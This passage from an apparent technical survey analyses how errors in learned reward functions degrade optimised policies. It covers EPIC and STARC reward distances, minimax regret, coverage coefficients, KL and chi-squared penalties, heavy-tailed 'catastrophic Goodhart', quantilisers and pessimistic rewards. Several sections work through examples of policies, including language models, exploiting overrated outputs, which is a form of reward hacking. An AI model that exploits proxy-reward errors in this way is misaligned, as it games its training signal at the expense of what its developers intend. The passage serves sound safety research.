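Rather than search for the best α and Φ, one can put both rewards into a standard form before comparing them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with a distance called EPIC, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. All potentials cancel in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and takes √((1−ρ)/2) as the distance. A positive factor does not affect a correlation, so rescaling disappears too. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and rescaling and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

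Gleave and colleagues prove that this distance bounds the loss of an optimal policy. In their experiments, the distance between a learned and a true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in unfamiliar environments. EPIC can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities. But it draws next states independently of the current state, so the distance reflects transitions that can never happen.

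Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's bound because it is proportional to the size of the true reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same value. A loss that is small relative to the rewards may then be as large as the entire difference in value between those policies. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

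Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, which uses the transition probabilities. One version fixes a policy π and replaces R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + γE[Vᵖ(s′)] − Vᵖ(s),

where Vᵖ is the value of π under R. This is shaping with Vᵖ as the potential, and the result is the advantage of taking action a once instead of following π. If π is optimal, this advantage is minus the action gap. The next steps are to divide each standardised reward by its size and to measure the distance between the results.

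Let π be the policy under which the robot takes the road. Only the shortcut then has a nonzero advantage. This advantage is −0.8 under the true reward, and dividing it by its absolute value gives −1.

| Learned reward | Uniform error | Loss allowed by 2ε/(1−γ) | Shortcut's advantage | After division | STARC distance | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3R | 2 | 40 | −2.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
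| R with the shaping above | 45 | 900 | −0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| R with the shortcut at 1.7 | 0.7 | 14 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| R with the shortcut at 2 | 1 | 20 | +0.2 | +1 | 2 | 0.8 |

The uniform error ranks these rewards badly, since the only harmful one has a smaller error than two of the harmless ones. The STARC distance correctly separates the harmful reward from the harmless ones. It is always 0 or 2 here because the robot has a single choice, but it varies continuously in tasks with more choices.

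Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss for every STARC distance. If R̂ scores a second policy at least as high as a first, switching from the first to the second lowers true value by at most U × (value range) × (STARC distance), where the value range is the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. For some such pair, the switch lowers true value by at least L × (value range) × (STARC distance). U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for the worst-case loss to be small relative to the value range. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

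The upper bound improves on the original theorem by measuring the distance between standardised rewards, and its proof applies the argument behind 2ε/(1−γ) to them. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorem shows only that they exist. An engineer who measures a distance of 0.1 therefore needs to calculate U for the task to find the maximum loss.

The lower bound also concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not include π̂. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0 and −50, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −5,000. Choosing the best-scoring option loses nothing. But a gamble that gives the worst option with probability 0.001 and the best option otherwise is truly worth about 0.95, while the proxy scores it at about −4, below the option worth 0. An agent that followed the proxy and had to choose between these two would lose about 0.95. The STARC distance is positive because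 of such comparisons, even if an unrestricted optimiser never has to make them.

To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and drew several random rewards for each. They compared 223 candidate measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards by how closely each measure correlated with the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

| Measure | Correlation with the loss |
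|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD, an earlier distance that uses the transitions | 0.782 |
| STARC, with sizes and distances based on squares | 0.856 |
| STARC, with sizes and distances based on absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's standard form with largest-error measures of size and distance | 0.052 |

Eight of the ten best measures used STARC's standard form. The last row, which is relevant to the uniform error, shows that measures based on the largest error barely predicted the typical loss in these tasks, even after shaping was removed. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how large the loss can be but doesn't describe how it varies below that limit. The rewards were also random, and errors in learned rewards may follow different patterns.

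Estimating a STARC distance in a large environment is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, although the exact distance is zero. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The estimates were in the right order, but sampling noise had inflated them, so they could not be used to estimate the loss.

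All these distances require a true reward for comparison, so they are mainly useful for testing and analysing learning methods. For instance, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much errors in the assumed model of human choice affect the inferred reward.

### Computing the worst case

An engineer who does not know the true reward may still know a set of rewards that contains it, such as all those within ε of R̂. The engineer can then choose the policy whose worst-case loss over that set is smallest. This criterion is called minimax regret, and Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with imprecise rewards in 2009.

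A more familiar form of caution is to maximise the worst-case value. Over the set of all rewards within ε of R̂, this changes nothing. Whatever policy π the agent follows, the worst reward in the set is R̂ − ε everywhere, so the worst-case value is

V̂(π) − ε/(1−γ).

The subtracted amount is the same for every policy, so π̂ remains the best choice. This kind of caution changes the choice only if the permitted error differs between states or actions, or if other limits on the rewards prevent lowering them all at once.

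Minimax regret can give a different answer because the reward that is worst for one policy may be good for another. In the earlier example with tied actions A and B, an agent that always takes B can lose 2ε per step. An agent that takes each action half the time loses at most ε per step. Over the whole horizon, mixing reduces the worst-case loss from 2ε/(1−γ) to ε/(1−γ).

Mixing helps less when there are more options. With n tied options and equal probabilities, the worst case is that one option is worth +ε and all the others −ε. The loss per step is then 2ε(1 − 1/n), which is 1.8ε for ten options and 1.998ε for a thousand.

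Mixing also helps less when one option has a clear lead. Suppose A scores g higher than B under R̂, with g below 2ε. Choosing A outright can lose up to 2ε − g. The best mixture chooses A with probability ½ + g/(4ε) and loses at most ε − g²/(4ε). As g approaches 2ε, that probability approaches 1 and both worst-case losses approach zero. If g exceeds 2ε, A must be better under the true reward. This is the action-gap argument applied to the lead under R̂, which an engineer can observe without knowing the true reward.

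For sequences of decisions, the largest loss of a policy π over all rewards within ε of R̂ is the maximum, over all policies β, of

V̂(β) − V̂(π) + (ε/(1−γ)) × (sum of absolute differences between the occupancy distributions of β and π).

If π is π̂, the difference V̂(β) − V̂(π) is at most zero. The sum is at most 2, so the result never exceeds 2ε/(1−γ). For the robot with the shortcut at 2 and ε = 1, the difference is −0.2 and the second term is 5.6. The robot can therefore lose at most 5.4 by taking the shortcut, compared with the general limit of 20. If it takes the shortcut with probability about 0.52 and the road otherwise, its worst-case loss falls to 2.8. Under the true reward, its expected loss falls from 0.8 to about 0.41.

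Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is computationally hard in general. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) shows that the problem becomes manageable for language models when each complete response is treated as a single action. A sufficiently flexible model can then solve it separately for each prompt.

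Their method limits the sum of the reward errors over all responses to a prompt, not the largest error. For minimax regret, they prove that a limit of 2ε on the sum leads to the same policy as a limit of ε on each response. That policy gives most of the probability to the response with the highest score and some to its close competitors. Suppose a reward model scores three answers at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and is wrong by at most 0.25 on each. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and loses at most 0.21, while always giving the first answer could lose 0.3.

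Limiting the sum does matter for worst-case value, because the worst error then falls on the most probable response. The criterion therefore penalises concentrating on any one response, however high its score. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, minimising worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value.

A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues sample a group of responses to each prompt and approximate the solution by adding a bonus to the responses' scores. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and evaluated the results with a larger one. The table gives each method's highest average improvement over the untrained policy during training, as measured by the larger reward model.

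| Training method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, smoothed bonus and adjustable error limit | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method without a correction | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, bonus for a single response | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The large shortfall of worst-case value fits the theory. The evidence for minimax regret is weaker, because the version that follows the exact formula and gives the bonus to a single response performed worse than GRPO. The successful version smooths the bonus over several responses and raises the error limit as the model moves away from its starting policy. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger judging model to calibrate the error limit and tune other settings, which may have favoured their method. Even at the method's best point, the training reward had risen by 2.53, while the judging model's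 score had risen by only 1.43.

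## What average accuracy guarantees: coverage and penalties for leaving the reference policy

An engineer can estimate the average error of a learned reward by comparing its scores with human judgements on a sample of cases. The sample does not reveal the largest error, so the uniform error usually remains unknown. The guarantee an average provides depends on which cases it covers, and the earlier split of the value loss into three differences shows which cases matter.

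Writing each value as the effective horizon times the average reward under the policy's occupancy turns the split into

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 1/(1−γ) × [(average of R − R̂ under π*) + (average of R̂ − R under π̂)].

The inequality becomes an equation if we subtract from its right-hand side the amount by which π̂'s value exceeds π*'s under R̂. For the robot that takes the overrated shortcut, the two averages are 0 and 0.1.

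Little value is lost if R̂ doesn't underrate what the best policy does, or overrate what the chosen policy does, by much on average. Uniform accuracy is a stronger condition, and replacing both averages with ε gives back the bound 2ε/(1−γ).

The condition on the chosen policy is harder to meet. The best policy does not depend on R̂, but the agent picks π̂ because it scores highly under R̂, and it may score highly because R̂ overrates it. Suppose there are 1,000 good answers worth 1 each and 1,000 poor answers worth 0. The errors of R̂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 for good answers and 0.5 for poor ones. The highest score is about 1.3 among the good answers and 1.6 among the poor ones, so the optimiser usually picks a poor answer. R̂ is right on average about both groups, but it overrates that answer by about 1.6.

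### Coverage coefficients

Training data can still guarantee something about π̂ if they contain enough of what π̂ does. Let ν be the distribution of the training data. An average under π̂ is the same as an average under ν in which each pair's error is multiplied by the ratio of its share under π̂ to its share under ν. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient of π̂, written Ĉ, and C* is the corresponding coefficient of π*. Then

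V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (C* + Ĉ)/(1−γ) × (average absolute error in the training data).

If the logs come from a robot that takes the shortcut on one run in a hundred, the shortcut makes up 0.001 of the data, compared with 0.10 of the time under π̂. Ĉ is therefore 100, while C* is about 1.01. The average absolute error in the logs is 0.001, so the loss is at most 10 × 101 × 0.001, or about 1.01, which is much lower than the uniform bound of 20. If the logs contain no shortcuts at all, Ĉ is infinite, and even an average error of zero doesn't bound the loss.

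Engineers often measure the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that the average error under the trained policy is at most √(1+χ²) times the root-mean-square error in training. Here 1+χ² is the average squared ratio under ν, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's distribution from ν. The factor √(1+χ²) never exceeds √Ĉ. For the robot it is about 5.3, so if the root-mean-square error is 0.032, the average error is at most 0.17. The true average error is 0.1.

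Coverage coefficients, also called concentrability coefficients, come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from fixed data. Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári used them in 2008 to analyse value iteration with fitted functions. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang examined why such analyses need the coefficients and when the coefficients are small. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models.

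For a language model, Tang and colleagues bound the factor √(1+χ²) by the product of a part for prompts and a part for responses. If users ask different questions from those in the training data, the prompt part can be large even when the model answers each question as before. A penalty for changing the model's responses limits only the response part.

The policy π̂ is unknown until training ends. Requiring the data to cover every possible policy would ensure that it covers π̂, but a policy can give probability 1 to a single response, so the coefficient would be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 fragments.

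Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a condition on reward functions instead. Their coefficient D is the largest possible ratio of the difference between two candidate reward functions at one point to their root-mean-square difference on the reference policy's responses. If the true reward is among the candidates, average accuracy then implies uniform accuracy, with ε at most D times the root-mean-square error. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, a well-chosen reference policy gives a D² of about d.

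Even in this best case, the guarantee can be weak for a large model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives 4,096 as the number of features in a seven-billion-parameter language model's representation. D is then about 64, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 guarantees only that the uniform error is at most 0.64.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) think that coverage assumptions of this kind rarely hold in high dimensions. They assume instead that the part of any feature vector outside the directions in the data shrinks as the data grow. Under this weaker assumption, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts. But their model trains on true rewards, so the result covers the loss from having too few prompts, not the loss from errors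 in a learned reward.

### A rare bad output

Training methods for language models usually limit the change in the policy with a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) of a policy π from the reference policy π₀ is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the policies are equal, and its unit is the nat. The penalised objective is

J(π) = (average of R under π) − KL(π‖π₀)/β,

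where β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes the penalty cheaper. This treats a complete response as a single action, so there is no later state to consider. With R̂ in place of R, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the reference probability of each response y by exp(βR̂(y)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Dandapanthula and colleagues give a simple example of how this can affect a rare error. A model gives a bad output with probability p and a good one otherwise. Good outputs have a true reward of 0, and the proxy also gives them 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the proxy gives them +1.

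Let p be 0.0001. The mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is 0.0001 × 2² = 0.0004, so the root-mean-square error is 0.02, while the uniform error is 2. An engineer who checks 1,000 outputs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no bad output at all. After training, the share of bad outputs is

p exp(β) / (p exp(β) + 1 − p).

| Optimisation strength β | Share of bad outputs | Increase over the reference policy |
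|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 7-fold |
| 5 | 1.5% | 146-fold |
| 8 | 23% | 2,297-fold |
| 10 | 69% | 6,878-fold |
| 15 | 99.7% | 9,970-fold |

The increase in the last column is the coverage coefficient of the trained policy. At β = 10, multiplying the average absolute error of 0.0002 by 6,878 gives 1.38, which is exactly how much the proxy overrates the trained policy. The coverage bound is therefore tight here, and the small training error did not prevent a large error after optimisation.

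The penalty does keep the coverage coefficient finite. If the proxy's scores span a range of B, no response can become more than exp(βB) times as likely (about 22,000 here). But this limit grows exponentially with β, so making an error rarer provides little protection. Bad outputs become the majority once β exceeds ln((1−p)/p), which is 9.2 for p = 0.0001. Making them a hundred times rarer would raise the threshold only to 13.8.

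The root-mean-square error of 0.02 is also large relative to the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, which is only 0.01. The proxy's typical error is therefore twice as large as the differences it should measure.

### Choosing where to collect labels

Coverage depends on the data as well as the policy, so an engineer can improve it by choosing which outputs people judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues start with a set of plausible reward functions and find, for each output, the highest probability that any policy optimised for one of them would give it. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and call the result the envelope distribution. Using a classical result by Yuri Shtarkov, they prove that drawing the outputs to be labelled from this distribution gives the smallest possible worst-case coverage coefficient, which equals the sum of the probabilities before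 rescaling.

If we treat all the bad outputs as one output, that sum is at most 2, because neither probability can exceed 1. Labels from the envelope would thus reduce the coverage coefficient from 6,878 to at most 2.

The advantage remains when there are many bad outputs and an engineer has to find and correct each one separately. With 100 equally likely kinds of bad output, the paper's theorem implies that about 1,500 labels from the envelope suffice to find them all with 95 per cent probability, provided the set of plausible rewards is wide enough. With the same probability, even 700,000 labels from the reference policy leave at least 12 kinds uncorrected, and training at β = 10 then produces bad outputs at least a fifth of the time. Envelope labels also worked better in the paper's experiments with clinical notes and trivia questions.

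The method still assumes that the set of plausible rewards contains the true one, which is an assumption about errors nobody has observed. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that this is typically impossible to verify.

### A quadratic bound for penalised training

When the errors are small everywhere, a KL penalty gives a better guarantee than the plain bound. Let the policy π*ᵦ maximise the penalised objective J for the true reward, and let π̂ᵦ maximise it for R̂. Substituting the formula for π*ᵦ into J shows that any policy π falls short of the maximum by KL(π‖π*ᵦ)/β, so the regret of π̂ᵦ is KL(π̂ᵦ‖π*ᵦ)/β.

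Dandapanthula and colleagues bound this by moving gradually from one reward to the other:

1. For t between 0 and 1, let Rₜ = R̂ + t(R − R̂), and let πₜ be the policy optimised for Rₜ. The path starts at π̂ᵦ and ends at π*ᵦ.
2. Let A(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(βRₜ) under π₀. Its slope is β times the average of R − R̂ under πₜ, and its second derivative is β² times the variance of R − R̂ under πₜ.
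3. Writing out the divergence gives KL(π̂ᵦ‖π*ᵦ) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0). This is how far the curve A rises above its starting tangent by t = 1.
4. By Taylor's theorem, that rise is at most half the largest second derivative.

Dividing by β gives

**J(π*ᵦ) − J(π̂ᵦ) ≤ (β/2) × (largest variance of R − R̂ along the path).**

If the uniform error is ε, the error lies between −ε and ε, so its variance is at most ε² and the regret is at most βε²/2. The penalty is the same under both rewards and cancels, so the three-difference argument also works for J and gives a bound of 2ε. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10, the quadratic bound is 0.0005 and the linear one is 0.02.

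The penalty makes the objective smooth and curved around its maximum. A small reward error therefore moves the chosen policy a distance proportional to ε, and the resulting loss in the objective is proportional to ε². Without the penalty, a tiny error can make the agent switch completely from one option to another.

The earlier example, in which two tied actions have true rewards +ε and −ε, shows that the quadratic bound is close to the best possible. If the reference policy takes each action half the time, training on R̂ leaves it unchanged, and its regret is ln(cosh(βε))/β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10, this is 0.000499, almost exactly the bound.

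The quadratic bound is tighter than the linear bound of 2ε only when ε is below 4/β. In the rare-bad-output example, ε is 2 and β is 10, so the quadratic bound is 20 and the linear bound is 4. The variance-based bound is 5, and the actual regret is about 1.26.

If we know only the error on the training data, we can replace the largest variance along the path with the variance in the training data times the largest coverage coefficient of any πₜ. Dandapanthula and colleagues state their theorem in this form. In the example, this form gives 13.8, because the coefficient of 6,878 outweighs the variance of 0.0004.

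### The penalty is part of the regret

A regret of βε²/2 is a loss in J, which includes the penalty, relative to π*ᵦ, which the penalty also holds near the reference policy. The policy may therefore lose more true reward than this. Of the regret of 1.26 in the example, 0.69 is lost reward and 0.57 is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The regret can be positive even when π̂ᵦ earns more true reward than π*ᵦ. If R̂ = 2R, for instance, training increases true reward but moves the policy further from the reference policy than is optimal for J.

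To compare true rewards alone, take any policy π. Since π*ᵦ maximises J and the penalty on π̂ᵦ is never negative, the true reward of π̂ᵦ falls short of that of π by at most

KL(π‖π₀)/β + βε²/2.

A weak optimiser loses value because it stays too close to the reference policy, and a strong one may lose value by exploiting errors. Choosing β to minimise the sum of these two losses gives ε√(2KL(π‖π₀)), which is again linear in ε. If π is 8 nats from the reference policy, this is 4ε, twice the limit of 2ε for an agent that optimises R̂ without a penalty. The quadratic rate therefore applies to an engineer who values staying close to the reference policy for its own sake. When the error is uniformly small, a KL penalty does not give this quadratic improvement to someone who cares only about true reward.

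Zhao and colleagues had already obtained a quadratic bound in 2024. They also include the penalty in the regret, which is at most β times the average squared error under a policy on the path, or βε² for a uniform error of ε. The later bound is half as large and uses the variance of the error instead of its average square. The variance is the better measure because it is unaffected by a constant added to every score, which is harmless here too. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons between responses cannot be used to identify such a constant, because they depend only on differences in reward.

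Zhao and colleagues study how many labels training needs. The average squared error of a fitted reward is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels. Doubling the labels therefore roughly halves a regret proportional to the squared error, while halving a regret proportional to the error itself takes about four times as many labels. They prove that no algorithm can in general improve on the faster of these two rates.

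Their algorithm collects labels in two stages. It first uses responses from the reference policy to learn a reward accurate to within 1/β everywhere, which takes a number of labels proportional to β²D². It then trains an intermediate policy on this reward and collects labels for that policy's responses. Two rewards within 1/β of the truth differ by at most 2/β, so no response can be more than exp(4), or about 55, times as likely under one optimised policy as under the other. The new labels therefore cover the final policy well, whichever of these rewards it optimises. But the first stage still needs a reward that is accurate everywhere, even if only to within 0.1 when β = 10, so the result depends on D being moderate.

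### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty may offer no protection without a limit on the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies whose scores have heavy tails under the reference policy, meaning the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

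The proof works by raising the probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c, which adds at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 and two kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL divergence if it was exp(−t) |
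|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no penalty by producing rarer and more extreme outputs, whereas with the exponential tail the penalty stays near 10 nats. The penalised objective for a heavy-tailed proxy has no maximum, however strong the penalty, so the quadratic bound does not apply.

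If the errors cause the heavy tail and true utility has a light one, a policy that barely differs from the reference policy has nearly the same average utility, even as its score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if utility and error are instead independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit, provided utility itself has no upper limit.

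Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow during training, in which case utility may grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed cap on the divergence. The policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, but to stay under the cap it has to reduce divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the score is large, the policy loses less by lowering their quality.

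A language model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues tested open-source reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed, and they point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But a bounded reward can still be inaccurate. In the rare-bad-output example, the proxy stays between 0 and 1, and the penalty still fails at β = 10.

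The formula for the penalised maximum explains why average accuracy is not enough here. Applying it to the error R̂ − R shows that, for every policy π,

average error under π ≤ [KL(π‖π₀) + ln(average of exp(β × error) under π₀)]/β.

The exponential weights rare, large errors so heavily that this average can be large even when the mean squared error is small. The average is infinite for heavy-tailed errors.

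### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence suits mean squared error better than KL divergence does, because limiting χ² also limits how much optimisation can multiply the root-mean-square error, by Tang and colleagues' inequality. In the rare-bad-output example, a policy within 1 nat of the reference policy in KL divergence can produce bad outputs up to 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if χ² is at most 1.

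Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a training method with a chi-squared penalty in 2024, and proved that its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison. A short calculation for one-step problems shows how this is possible. Let m be the mean squared error under the reference policy, and let the agent maximise R̂ minus λ times χ². Then:

1. For any policy, the average error is at most √((1+χ²)m), which is at most λ(1+χ²) + m/(4λ) because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one.
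2. The penalty therefore offsets the part of the possible overrating that grows with χ², and only m/(4λ) and a constant remain.
3. Comparing the trained policy with any policy π gives a shortfall in true reward of at most 2λ(1+χ²(π)) + m/(2λ), where χ²(π) is the divergence of π.
4. The best choice of λ reduces this to twice the root-mean-square error times √(1+χ²(π)).

The result no longer depends on the coverage of the trained policy. In the example, a policy that always gives good outputs has a χ² of almost zero, so the shortfall is at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. With the best λ, which is about 0.01, the trained policy produces bad outputs only 0.5 per cent of the time. The guarantee needs no limit on the largest error, but it is weak when the comparison is with a policy that the data cover poorly.

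Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan obtain a guarantee from correlation. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an unrelated remainder, and changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². If r is positive, a policy that raises the proxy by g therefore raises the true reward by at least

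[g − √((1−r²)χ²)]/r.

For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. In the rare-bad-output example, r is −1 because outputs differ in only one way, and the proxy gets that difference backwards. The problem is visible in the correlation but not in the root-mean-square error, which is only 0.02. However, an engineer could measure the correlation only with a sample that contains bad outputs.

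For sequences of decisions, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing occupancy distributions instead of the actions taken in each state. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw's group showed a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective. In the robot example, this is because changing one action at the depot can determine where the robot spends the rest of its time, and the exact requirement depends on that occupancy.

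### Quantilisers

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as an alternative to maximising agents, limit the coverage coefficient directly. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's outputs by their proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is at most 1/q.

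This leads to Taylor's guarantee that if a harm averages c under the reference policy, it averages at most c/q under the quantiliser. The engineer does not have to know what the harm is or how the proxy misjudges it. With q = 0.01, bad outputs in the example can occur at most 1 per cent of the time (0.0001/0.01).

A quantiliser also has the highest average proxy score of all policies that make no output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. By the three-difference argument, its loss relative to any other such policy is therefore at most 2/q times the average absolute error under the reference policy. In the example, this bound is 0.04 and the actual loss is 0.01.

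Drawing n outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. An output can be kept only if it is drawn, so it becomes at most n times as likely as under the reference policy. With n = 100, bad outputs again occur at most 1 per cent of the time.

The protection depends on the reference policy being safe. If one in a hundred of its outputs were disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose only disastrous outputs. Staying close to the reference policy also limits the possible improvement, since an excellent output that the policy produces once in a million attempts remains rare. A smaller q does not necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if independent errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true utility, the average utility of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises,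 because the highest scores are then almost all due to error.

### Pessimism under uncertainty

The remaining approach changes the reward instead of restricting the policy. If an engineer has an error limit b(s, a) for each state-action pair, the agent can maximise the cautious reward R̂ − b. As long as the limits are correct, this reward never exceeds the true one, so it cannot overrate the chosen policy. Only the underrating of the best policy remains in the exact requirement, and the value loss is at most

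2/(1−γ) × (average of b under π*).

The data now need to cover only what the best policy does. Pessimism helps when the engineer knows where R̂ is unreliable, but if b is the same everywhere, it changes nothing, as with the worst-case criterion in the last section. According to Li and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that such pessimism leads to a small loss when the reward comes from human comparisons. The method still relies on a uniform premise, because although the error may be large in places, b has to be a correct limit on it everywhere the agent might go.

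In practice, engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and checking how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to combine their scores from an imaginary adversary that can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If the adversary's penalty has the same strength as the policy's, the cautious reward for a response is

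−(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−β × score)).

For normally distributed scores, this equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance. It approaches the mean when optimisation is weak and the lowest score when optimisation is strong. Rules that engineers had used separately are therefore special cases of one formula. The following figures are for a response that eight of ten models score at 1 and two score at −1, giving a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64.

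| Optimisation strength β | Cautious reward | Mean minus β/2 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 10, the normal approximation is lower than the lowest score any model gave, which is too pessimistic even for the worst case. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution beyond its variance.

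They do not prove a limit on the loss, and the correction helps only if the models disagree more where their errors are larger. Models trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes. If all ten gave the bad outputs in the earlier example a score of +1, the variance would be zero, the cautious reward would equal the ordinary one, and training at β = 10 would again produce bad outputs 69 per cent of the time.

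## Why training data rarely give uniform accuracy

Pessimism requires a correct error limit for each input, and the bound 2ε/(1−γ) requires a single ε that holds for all inputs. Sampling can provide both in a small MDP.

Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs and engineers can sample the reward of each pair as often as they like. Each sample is a random number between 0 and 1 with expected value R(s, a), and R̂(s, a) is the average of n samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

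P(|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.01 and n = 64,500, the right-hand side is about five in a million. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 averages is off by more than 0.01 is at most 10,000 times that, or 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the uniform error is at most 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the policy that is optimal for R̂ then loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

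This takes 645 million samples in total, and halving ε would quadruple the number. The number of samples per pair grows slowly as pairs are added, reaching only about 87,500 for a million pairs. For the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 word fragments, the formula gives just 5.4 million samples per response, but nobody can sample every response even once. A reward model has to infer the rewards of unjudged responses from those that people have judged, so its uniform accuracy depends on assumptions about the true reward.

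### Spikes between the samples

*Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) studies a learner that assumes only that the unknown function is a neural network of a known design. The network takes d inputs between 0 and 1 and has L layers of up to 3d units, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No weight exceeds c in absolute value.

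The learner has several advantages over a real reward model. It observes the function's exact value at m points, can choose each point in the light of the earlier ones, and has unlimited computing time. Even so, to recover every such function to within 1/1024 everywhere, it needs at least

m ≥ 2ᵈ × cᵈᴸ × (3d)ᵈ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾

samples. For 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The network itself has only about 11,000 weights.

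The proof relies on a spike that falls between the samples. Dividing each of 15 inputs into ten intervals gives 10¹⁵ cells. If there are fewer samples than cells, at least one cell is empty. Some network in the class is zero everywhere except for a spike in that cell, so the sampled values are all zero whether or not the spike exists. Larger weights and more layers allow steeper spikes, which increases the number of samples needed.

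The spike, with height 1 in one of 10¹⁵ cells, adds at most 10⁻¹⁵ to the average error. For average squared error, the number of samples needed in standard learning theory results grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

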